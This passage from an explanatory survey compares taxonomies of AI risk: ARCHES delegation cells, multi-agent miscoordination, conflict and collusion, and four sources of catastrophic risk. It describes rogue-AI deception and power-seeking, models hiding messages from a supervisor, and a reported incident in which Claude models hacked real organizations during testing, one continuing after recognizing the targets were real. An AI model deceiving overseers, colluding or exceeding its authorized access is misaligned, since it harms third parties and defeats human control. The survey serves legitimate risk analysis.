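Critch and Krueger treat shutting down an AI system separately from instructing it because a shutdown can override all other instructions, although it could be considered an instruction itself.

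Four cases of delegation and three abilities make 12 cells. The same ability can require different things in different cells. One owner of one robot needs a working off switch, while several owners also have to agree on who may use it. With a fleet, switching off one robot may leave the rest running.

Critch and Krueger use the cells to organize 29 research directions. Twelve concern single/single delegation, eight single/multi, five multi/single and four multi/multi. A direction that is useful in several cells appears only in the earliest one, so these numbers do not measure how much attention each cell needs. They chose the order because they expect research on one person and one system to help with larger numbers, and understanding a system to help people instruct and control it.

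Products can have the opposite effect from research. If somebody worked out how to make one powerful system serve one person, companies might sell copies to many customers before anyone understood how the copies would interact. Critch and Krueger expect strong pressure toward involving more people and systems, because outsiders would want a share of control over a powerful system, its creators might quarrel over its use, and competitors would try to reproduce it.

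Critch and Krueger recommend studying multi/multi delegation before anybody needs the results, because people cannot learn from a mistake that causes extinction. They do not predict that society would fail to cope. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage.

### A separate list of scenarios

*ARCHES* also lists ways in which AI could cause human extinction. The list relies on the idea of prepotent AI, which would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which people could not stop. Critch and Krueger call such a system misaligned if humanity could not survive its effects. They sort the arrival of misaligned prepotent AI into five scenarios:

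- Uncoordinated development: no single team is primarily responsible for the technology. For example, one group's system might acquire a missing ability from an algorithm that another group has published.
- Unrecognized prepotence: one team is responsible but does not realize that the system is or will become unstoppable.
- Unrecognized misalignment: the team knows the system will be unstoppable but wrongly believes that people could survive it.
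- Involuntary deployment: the team recognizes both dangers, but the system gets out through an accident, a theft or its own efforts.
- Voluntary deployment: the team releases the system out of indifference, malice or confusion.

These scenarios form a decision tree, and they are exhaustive for the same reason as the later accountability tree. Critch and Krueger also list four social conditions that make the scenarios more likely: unsafe races between developers, economic displacement of people by AI, human enfeeblement through reliance on machines, and poor public discussion of the danger. They do not claim that this list of conditions is exhaustive. Their account of economic displacement resembles the later production web.

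Critch and Krueger connect their list of risks to their grid of research directions by noting which risks each direction could reduce. The same risk can appear in more than one cell of the grid. Research on making AI systems transparent, for example, belongs to single/single comprehension and could reveal both prepotence and misalignment. Both risks also appear under single/multi delegation, because a fleet of AI systems may coordinate so badly that it pollutes its surroundings, or so well that it can bargain with governments.

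The list and the grid also cover different people. The list, like the accountability tree, covers the teams that build a technology, whereas the grid covers the stakeholders who delegate to it. Critch and Krueger do not cross the five scenarios with the four cases of delegation, which would give 20 cells.

### When every AI system serves its own user

A solution for one person and one AI system may fail for many because their interests conflict. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose Ann and Ben each have such an assistant. The table gives invented payoffs, with Ann's first:

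| | Ben's assistant books one table | Ben's assistant books every table it can |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's assistant books one table | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ann's assistant books every table it can | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben's assistant books one table, Ann gets 4 if hers overbooks and 3 if it doesn't. If Ben's assistant overbooks, she gets 2 if hers does too and 1 if it doesn't. Overbooking is better for Ann either way, and the same is true for Ben. Two faithful assistants are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where both overbook and each user gets 2 instead of the 3 they would have got if both assistants had booked one table. Making Ann's assistant more faithful to her would not help, because it already does what is best for her.

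The two multiplicity axes help to show that the dilemma comes from having two stakeholders with separate interests. If Ann and Ben were a couple who cared only about their combined payoff, they would count as one stakeholder, still with two AI systems. They would compare totals of 6, 5 and 4, and each assistant would book one table. A single system serving both users could also book one table for each, although it would have to decide between them if only one table remained.

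The argument also works for larger groups. Suppose *n* people can each gain a benefit *b* from overbooking, which causes a total cost *c* that everyone shares equally. One person gains from overbooking if *b* is greater than *c*/*n*, while the group loses if *b* is less than *c*. The interests of the individual and the group therefore conflict when

*c*/*n* < *b* < *c*

With one person, *c*/*n* equals *c*, so no value of *b* satisfies the condition. With 100 people, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 2, each person gains 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 by overbooking. But if all of them overbook, each ends up with 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than if none had, even though every assistant served its user faithfully.

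Restaurants could solve this by charging deposits. AI systems might also have some solutions that people lack. Critch and Krueger cite work showing that programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate in ways that other programs cannot. Hammond and colleagues mention that an agent facing a near copy of itself might cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Both solutions depend on how the systems are built, and competing companies may not want to publish their code or use similar models. The same abilities could also help sellers keep prices high.

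### The flash crash of 2010

Critch and Krueger use the flash crash of 6 May 2010 as their historical analogy for multi/multi delegation. The Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The CFTC and SEC themselves expressed no view on the report's conclusions.

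According to the official chronology quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, at 2:32 p.m. in an already volatile market. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index, and the group was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was designed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

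High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes CFTC chairman Gary Gensler as saying that much of the day's volume came from fast traders and other market makers passing positions back and forth.

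This matters because the fund's program based its sales on trading volume. If fast traders doubled the volume by trading with one another, a program set to 9 per cent would double its sales, even if nobody new wanted to hold the contracts.

By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The E-Mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilized when trading resumed, and the E-Mini rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. Meanwhile the disruption had spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40.

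According to Kirilenko and colleagues' summary of the report, the investigators blamed the fund's selling program in combination with other algorithmic trading and obscure ways of submitting orders. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, also saw no single cause and pointed to bad economic news from Europe. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange defended the fund's orders as legitimate. In a reply reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said they made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9 per cent while the program was running. But even a small share of volume could be too much for the market if most of the total came from traders who intended to sell again within seconds.

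Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of individual trades and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at the best available price before slower traders could reach them. Critch and Krueger go further and call the crash a consequence of competing stakeholders' use of trading algorithms. Kirilenko and colleagues' finding rules out only the high-frequency traders as the original cause, not algorithms in general, since the fund's selling program was also an algorithm.

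All three human abilities were inadequate in the crash. The fund's instructions did not account for price, and traders did not foresee how their programs would interact. Each firm could switch off its own program, but only the exchange could stop everyone at once. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short trading pauses, which apply this control to the whole market.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

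*ARCHES* records that many AI systems are involved but not how they fail. Hammond and colleagues divide such failures further by asking whether people want the AI agents to cooperate, and whether the agents have the same, partly shared or opposed goals. This gives three failure modes:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict: agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that another choice could have improved for at least one of them without making any of them worse off. Overbooking by Ann's and Ben's assistants is an example.
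- Collusion: agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as when sellers keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues think that miscoordination will probably decline as AI agents get better at communicating and reasoning. Conflict and collusion could get worse, however, because more capable agents may act on the same incentives more effectively.

They add seven risk factors through which failures can arise:

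- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not.
- Network effects: small changes in the agents or their connections alter the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training or competition favours undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents react to one another in feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises.
- Emergent agency: a group has abilities or goals that no member has.
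- Multi-agent security: interacting agents create new opportunities for attack.

The scheme is looser than a grid of three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) by seven factors. Hammond and colleagues describe the factors as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and one case can involve several. A case may also have no failure mode, as with five of the 13 case studies in their table. One of these is the flash crash, which they list under network effects and destabilising dynamics. They explain that some failures come from incompetence or vulnerability rather than from the agents' goals. That is reasonable, but a fourth category for such cases would make the scheme easier to use.

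### Evidence for the failure modes

Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination by asking two driving models to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one version of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of moving right and another on an Indian convention of moving left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the researchers deliberately trained the two versions to behave incompatibly. The result shows that skills which work separately can fail together, but not how often real vehicles would have this problem.

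*GovSim*, a 2024 test that Hammond and colleagues summarize, is closer to the restaurant example. AI agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or an environment they could pollute, and had to avoid exhausting it. Of the 15 language models tested, even the most advanced prevented collapse in only 54 per cent of cases. When one agent took too much, others often did the same.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) removes this temptation to take more. In its experiments, an agent can help others by sending them information, and its own payoff is the same whether or not it does. Selfish calculation or a difficult strategic choice therefore cannot explain a failure to cooperate. The experiments also show a gap in Hammond and colleagues' scheme, which would count withholding information as conflict because the agents' goals are not identical, even though no agent gains from it.

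Some of the evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. In a study that Hammond and colleagues report, profit margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations competed, and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. The algorithms had probably learned not to undercut one another. Language models can also hide messages from a supervisor. In one experiment, GPT-4 passed on concealed information without detection in 26 per cent of attempts, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5.

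Two papers from 2026 examine whether safer individual agents make a safer group. One of them, *Alignment Backfire*, reports 1,584 simulations, with three models in 16 languages, that varied the proportion of agents instructed to behave safely. Increasing this proportion improved the group's behaviour in English but made it worse in Japanese. The improvement in English appeared across the models, while the worsening in Japanese was specific to Llama, Meta's model family. The experiments used written instructions, so they do not show that safety training would have the same effect.

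The other paper, *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), compares single agents with groups whose members have assigned roles. The finding in its title concerns the move from single/single to single/multi delegation. A company might make that move simply to get more work done, without changing who gives the orders.

### Whether numbers cause the harm

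One could object that the number of people and AI systems involved describes a risk's setting but does not identify its cause. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) attributes failures among AI agents to differences in information and goals, which economists have long studied in relationships between employers and employees. These differences can also exist between one person and one AI system. The driving experiment supports the objection too, since the number of models stayed the same but failures rose from 5 to 77.5 per cent because the models followed different conventions.

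But the number of stakeholders can matter even when the assistants' abilities and loyalty stay the same. In the overbooking formula, let the benefit be 1 and the total cost 2. A single user would bear the whole cost and lose 1, so a faithful assistant would not overbook. With three users, each bears only a third of the cost of their own overbooking, about 0.67, and gains 0.33 from it, so a faithful assistant would overbook. If all three overbook, each user loses 1.

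The problem arises because each user can pass part of the cost of overbooking to others, and the number of users determines how much. A deposit that made users pay the full cost would remove the problem however many users there were. Having more participants also doesn't always make the outcome worse. German petrol margins rose most where only two stations competed, probably because two sellers can avoid a price war more easily than many can.

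The number of stakeholders is still a useful axis because it changes the remedy. An engineer can fix an assistant that misunderstands Ann, but if Ann's and Ben's assistants overbook while each faithfully follows its user's wishes, preventing this requires a rule or agreement that covers both users. The case for counting AI systems is weaker because the boundary between one system and several is vague, and an organization differs from a single agent in its division of labour as well as its number of agents. Someone investigating a failure would learn more by also recording what information the agents shared, what goals they had and who could stop them all.

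## Malicious use, AI race, organizational failure and rogue AI

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts AI risks into four sources: malicious people, competition, accident-prone organizations, and AI systems that escape human control. This identifies what went wrong, whereas counting the people and AI systems involved shows only how many parties a remedy has to cover. The paper, written at the Center for AI Safety for a general audience, gives each source its own remedies.

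### Malicious use

Malicious use is the intentional use of AI to cause widespread harm. AI makes this more likely by giving more people the necessary skills. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people can already create new pathogens, and argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and equipment. If so, an AI assistant that multiplied that number by ten would make an engineered pandemic about ten times as likely. Assuming proportionality is reasonable while the chance is small, provided the newly capable people are as likely to attack as the experts.

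In the main example of malicious use, a biotechnology company shares an AI model with approved researchers, and somebody leaks it. An extremist group that lacked the expertise to make a deadly virus uses the model to make one, and millions die. A single group can cause such a catastrophe even if everyone else acts responsibly.

Malicious use also includes governments and companies using AI for surveillance, censorship or manipulation to entrench their own power. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to the most dangerous models, screening customers, improving the detection of disease outbreaks and making developers legally liable for harm. They also want democratic checks on whoever controls the systems, because restricting AI to a few people to stop terrorists could help those few dominate everyone else.

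### The AI race

In an AI race, competition pushes countries and companies to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control to it, although this is in nobody's interest overall. Hendrycks and colleagues explain how a leader could knowingly accept a risk of extinction. Suppose giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Let *E* be the harm from extinction and *D* the harm from defeat, and suppose the weapons guarantee victory unless they escape control. The leader then expects less harm from autonomy if 0.10 × *E* is less than 0.99 × *D*, which means *E* is less than 9.9 times *D*. A leader who thinks defeat would destroy the nation might accept that gamble, and people in every other country would share the risk of extinction.

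The main example is an automated war. Military officials fear a surprise attack too fast for people to answer, so they let AI systems retaliate without human approval. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their rivals to do so. One system then reports an attack that never happened, and the two sides' weapons exchange strikes before anybody finds the error. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a false warning of American missiles and judged it a malfunction. An automated system might have launched a counterstrike.

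Companies face similar pressure to release products early and replace their staff with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues add that competition also selects among AI systems, so those that make money and are hard to switch off will spread, even if nobody wanted the second property. Their proposed remedies include safety regulations that apply to all competitors, international agreements with verification, and a rule that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons. They also suggest that countries could eventually develop advanced AI in a joint public project, similar to CERN in particle physics.

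### Organizational risks and the theory of accidents

Organizational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop and deploy them. Such accidents can happen without a malicious person or a close rival. For example, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax in 1979 after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, killing at least 66 people. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, when the space race had largely faded.

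The Challenger disaster is a less clear example than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, because they also blame a NASA culture that put the pace of launches ahead of safety. An organization can evidently create time pressure without a rival. This supports separating organizational risks from races, but it also means that cases cannot be classified by haste alone.

The theory behind the category comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are inevitable in complex systems. Their parts interact in ways nobody can completely foresee, so minor faults can combine into a serious one. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a maintenance tag covered the position lights for some valves, so the operators didn't notice that a critical valve was closed. A designer could have checked the valve, the lights and the tagging procedure separately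 without finding the problem.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to be harder to manage than nuclear power. Engineers understand reactors well and test their components to extremes, whereas nobody fully understands how modern AI systems work, and the systems are not very reliable. A small error can also have a large effect. OpenAI researchers tidying up their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward for a model they were training to write helpful, uplifting text. Overnight the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the training.

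Even if organizations cannot eliminate accidents, they can keep them from becoming catastrophes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend loose coupling, which means separating the parts of a system so that one failure is less likely to set off others. They also recommend backups for essential components and designs that fail in the least harmful way.

Hendrycks and colleagues think good management matters, although Perrow's argument might suggest that it makes little difference. They cite research on high reliability organizations, which avoid catastrophes while running hazardous systems such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organizations are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses, encourage staff to report mistakes, look for dangers that seem unlikely and practise responding to surprises.

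Such habits depend on a safety culture, in which people treat safety as one of their main goals and can raise concerns without fear of punishment. They question whether current procedures are safe and consider how an attacker might make a system fail. Without this culture, even a good safeguard can be useless. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, who said that until 1977 the US Air Force set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros.

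High reliability organizations may be an optimistic model for AI companies. Air traffic controllers repeat similar operations every day and can learn from a long record of near misses, while a company training its most capable model yet is doing something new. Some organizations may also have avoided catastrophes partly through luck. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that these organizations' practices are not a complete solution and that organizations will have to adapt them to AI.

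They also use the Swiss cheese model, which represents each safeguard as a slice of cheese with holes. A danger gets through only if the holes line up, so an organization should combine safeguards with different weaknesses, such as information security and monitoring for unusual behaviour. The model has the same limitation as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' layers of defence, because managers who don't care about safety can weaken every safeguard.

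Most of the remedies apply these ideas. Companies would hire outside "red teams" to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, show that their plans are safe before training begins, and release new models gradually. A chief risk officer would review important decisions, and internal auditors would report directly to the board. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that at least 30 per cent of a company's research scientists should work on safety. They want companies to measure a model's capabilities as well as its safety, because training that makes a model less offensive can also make it better at planning and coding, and so increase the overall danger.

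### Rogue AI

Rogue AI systems pursue goals that conflict with people's interests, and people cannot control them. Malicious users, races and accidents also occur with other dangerous technologies, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider this risk unique to AI. They describe four mechanisms:

- Proxy gaming: a system achieves a measurable goal without doing what its designers wanted. In a boat-racing game, an AI agent scored more points by repeatedly hitting the same three targets than it would have by finishing the course.
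- Goal drift: a system's goals change as it adapts. It might start to value something for its own sake that was once only a means, as people sometimes do with money. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this part of their account as the most speculative.
- Power-seeking: a system acquires resources or resists being switched off because this helps it achieve almost any ambitious goal.
- Deception: a system behaves well while people are watching, and pursues other goals once they can no longer stop it.

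The main example combines several of these risks. A company tests and retrains a system until it passes every safety test. The system has learned to pass the tests, but it still aims to preserve itself. After its release it behaves helpfully, because otherwise people would shut it down. Once people depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, it secures its hardware and begins to act against them.

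The remedies for rogue AI rely more on technical research than those for the other sources of risk. Hendrycks and colleagues want better methods for making models honest, understanding how they work internally, and finding and removing hidden behaviour. Until such methods exist, they recommend keeping AI out of critical infrastructure and other settings where shutting it down would be very disruptive. They also propose an international off-switch, and legal liability for cloud companies whose computers run rogue systems.

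### Intent and the location of the fault

Hendrycks and colleagues match four kinds of AI risk with four kinds of cause. Malicious use is intentional, the AI race is environmental or structural, organizational risks are accidental, and rogue AI is internal. They cite a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy for these terms. However, "intentional" and "accidental" describe what people wanted, while "structural" and "internal" describe where the fault lies, so one catastrophe could easily fit two categories. For example, if a company unknowingly trained a power-seeking system, the resulting catastrophe would be both accidental and internal.

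Asking the two questions separately gives eight cells. The table shows where Hendrycks and colleagues' discussion places each combination:

| Where the fault lies | A person intends the harm | No person intends the harm |
|---|---|---|
| User | Malicious use | No clear category |
| Organization that develops or runs the AI | Malicious use | Organizational risks |
| Relations between competitors | AI race | AI race |
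| AI system | Malicious use or rogue AI | Rogue AI |

The cell with no clear category contains careless users, such as someone who gives an AI agent an open-ended task at home and ignores the damage it does. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice, but they discuss it under malicious use. Their example is a research team that publishes a biological AI model because it alone thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. The team means no harm, so the example would fit better under organizational risks.

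The AI race occupies two cells because it includes both deliberate attacks with autonomous weapons and wars that start from a false alarm. Malicious use and rogue AI share the cell for people who deliberately create dangerous AI agents. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity, under malicious use. They also warn, under rogue AI, that people might build power-seeking AI with malicious intent.

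The four categories are therefore closer to a short decision tree than a grid. The first question is whether anybody intended the harm. If so, the case is malicious use. If not, the next question is whether the fault lies in competition, an organization or an AI system. This tree reproduces the scheme except for deliberate wars and a few misplaced examples like the research team, but it has the same disadvantage as the accountability tree. In the bioterrorism story, the extremists intended the harm, but they got the model through a leak, which was a security failure. Labeling the case only as malicious use omits the leak, which the company could have prevented.

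### Whether a race belongs beside the other three

The main objection to the scheme is that a race increases the chance of the other three risks, so it belongs earlier in the chain of causes. Hendrycks and colleagues call all four proximate, or immediate, causes. But a race usually causes harm by making people hurry, which leads to a leak, an accident or a loss of control. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) separates risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks. Grey and Segerie likewise call competition a risk amplifier. They also class accidents and corporate indifference as amplifiers, so much of what Hendrycks and colleagues count as organizational risk would no longer be a main category.

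Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same connections themselves. A race could lead a company to spend less on information security, and someone malicious could then obtain a leaked model. A race combined with a weak safety culture could lead researchers to mistake progress in capabilities for progress in safety, leaving less time to learn how to control the systems. In a military race, more powerful and autonomous weapons would make any loss of control deadlier. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that people should support both broad social measures and technical research on controlling AI.

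Their story about weak safety culture also shows how hard it is to isolate one source of risk. A chief risk officer warns that a company's next model could help hackers, but the other executives reply that competitors do much less about safety. The company goes ahead, and terrorists later use one of its models to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The story is meant to illustrate organizational risk, but it also involves competition and malicious use.

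The importance of the AI race depends on whether we count only the catastrophes it causes directly or also those it makes more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues think an existential catastrophe would most probably result from people's failure to cooperate in ending these races. Suppose, with invented figures, that the immediate cause of a catastrophe is malicious use with a probability of 2 per cent, an organizational accident with 2 per cent, rogue AI with 4 per cent, and the race itself with 1 per cent. If only one of these can happen, the total is 9 per cent, and the race seems the least important. But if ending the race would also halve the other three probabilities, the total would fall to 4 per cent. The race would then account for five of the nine percentage points, even though it was the immediate cause of only one.

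Moving the race to a list of amplifiers would not work perfectly either, because a race can also cause harm directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a country might start a war to keep a rival from obtaining artificial general intelligence (AGI). Such a war would need no malicious use of AI, no accident and no rogue system, and could begin before AGI existed. Competition could also lead people to hand over so much work to AI that they lose the skills to govern themselves. The best solution is to record competitive pressure separately for every case and keep a category for harms that competition causes directly.

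The choice of remedy depends on why countries race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two countries gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this model partly because the winner would also suffer from misaligned AI or a preventive war. In their example, if these dangers reduced the lone racer's payoff by more than 1, it would get less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Neither country would then have a reason to race if it trusted the other to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against a rival who is certain to race, so reliable verification could matter more than punishment.

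A remedy for one category of risk can also affect another. To keep alignment techniques from increasing the risk of misuse, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest more robust models, methods for controlling AI and, above all, good governance.

### The breaches during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed incidents that could count as either an organizational failure or a small case of rogue AI. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment. Anthropic found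 six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

Accounts of the event point to different categories. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment, which sounds like rogue AI. Anthropic said the models had not deliberately tried to escape and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, calls the event a malfunction of the AI systems but attributes it to the misconfigured tests.

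Most of the evidence suggests an organizational failure. As in Perrow's theory, two errors combined. The models had a live internet connection and a false instruction, which together led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Without the connection, they could not have reached anyone outside. If Anthropic had told them about it, they might have been more careful.

Several safeguards had overlapping gaps. Anthropic and its partner had not properly checked every route to the internet before the tests, and they could have monitored the runs and reviewed the records more thoroughly. The tests also left out the protections Anthropic adds to its released models, because the aim was to measure what the models could do. Anthropic believes those protections would have blocked the behaviour.

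But the models also responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real in all four of its runs and continued each time. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, where its actions would be wrong, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model had a goal of its own, and said the runs were not a controlled comparison. Still, the differences suggest that the models were partly at fault, and Anthropic plans more training to address Mythos 5's behaviour.

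A company that sells AI has an interest in blaming its test procedures rather than its models. However, Anthropic published details that count against its own conclusion and was discussing an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The event belongs under both organizational failure and rogue AI, because better isolation would have protected the three organizations whatever the models did, and better training would help if isolation failed again for another reason.

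### The promise to pause

Anthropic also provided a test case for the race category with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework published in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

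Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a press statement quoted by Firstpost. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi thought that attributing the change to competitive pressure was an oversimplification but did not seem wrong.

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) emphasized other problems. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly on safety and were prioritizing competitiveness and economic growth. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report, according to which protection against the most capable state hackers is currently impossible and will likely require help from national security agencies.

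Unclear tests and state hackers would trouble even a company with no rivals, but such a company could pause until it had solved these problems without falling behind anyone. Pausing would still lose it revenue, so competition is not the only possible motive, but by Anthropic's own account it is part of the explanation. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The decision can therefore reasonably be called a case of racing, though other obstacles contributed.

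Hendrycks and colleagues had already used Anthropic as an example in 2023. Former OpenAI employees founded the company to focus more on safety, but later came to believe it had to sell products. However, rivalry can also raise standards, which the race category does not cover. Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

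The decision also illustrates the problem of causal order. Dropping a promise harmed nobody directly. If a catastrophe followed, its immediate cause would probably be misuse, an accident or a loss of control, and recording only that cause would omit the decision that made the catastrophe more likely.

### Google DeepMind's four areas and the international report's three groups

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide risks into four areas, mainly by who the adversary is. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. Mistakes have no adversary and happen because the world is complex, while structural risks come from incentives and culture. Shah and colleagues do not claim that these areas are exhaustive.

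Their definition of misuse is narrower than Hendrycks and colleagues' malicious use because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent. A company deliberately using its own AI to seize power would therefore not count as misuse, though Hendrycks and colleagues include such cases under malicious use. It would not count as structural risk either, since the company could have prevented the harm by behaving differently. The omission makes some sense in a developer's plan for dealing with its customers, but a government would need a category for dangerous developers.

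The two papers also disagree about accidents. Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary measures such as testing and staged deployment to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because such measures already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident, because testing cannot reveal every way the parts of a complex system might interact.

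Part of this disagreement comes from different standards of severity. Shah and colleagues consider only harm large enough to affect humanity significantly. Chernobyl and the Sverdlovsk anthrax release show that serious accidents happen despite safety measures, but neither was a catastrophe on that scale. These accidents also do not show how well the same measures would work for AI systems that operate in many places at once.

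The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses three broader groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, which Shah and colleagues separate into mistakes and misalignment. An unreliable medical program would therefore be in the same group as a system that deceives its overseers, although better testing might fix the program but only teach the deceptive system to hide its behaviour.

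Systemic risks differ from structural risks in that they concern the effects of widespread AI use, whatever the incentives behind it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) summarizes the previous edition, whose systemic risks included market concentration, effects on jobs, and harm to privacy and the environment. In the 2026 edition, the systemic risks group has sections on the labour market and human autonomy. None of that edition's risk sections is devoted to competition between developers.

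The table compares where each scheme would put the same kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer uses AI to attack others | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious use |
| A developer uses its own AI to attack others | Malicious use | No clear area | Malicious use |
| Competition leads to harm that no single party could prevent | AI race | Structural risks | Systemic if it comes from widespread use |
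| A company's poor procedures lead to an accident | Organizational risks | No separate area; mistakes if the AI did not know it would cause harm | Malfunctions if the AI failed |
| An AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent | Rogue AI | Misalignment | Malfunctions |

These choices affect how the breaches at Anthropic are classified. A model that wrongly believed it was in a simulation made a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense. Opus 4.7 is harder to place because it recognized that its targets were real but apparently assumed they were part of the challenge. Shah and colleagues define "knowing" broadly enough to include a model trained to believe that a harmful action is good, so Opus 4.7's later actions might count as misalignment. The international report would classify all the runs as malfunctions. Only Hendrycks and colleagues have a category for people's failure to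 check the internet connection.

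## Coding each AI risk on several independent attributes

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, anyone classifying the breaches during Anthropic's tests has to choose between organizational failure and rogue AI, or count them under both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar problem, since its three groups are by its own account neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

Some researchers classify each risk by several attributes instead of choosing one. They ask separate questions, such as who caused the risk, whether anybody expected it and when it arose, and record all the answers. Two risks can then match on one question and differ on another, and users can search a database of risks by any combination of answers.

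### Early grids of timing, cause and AI level

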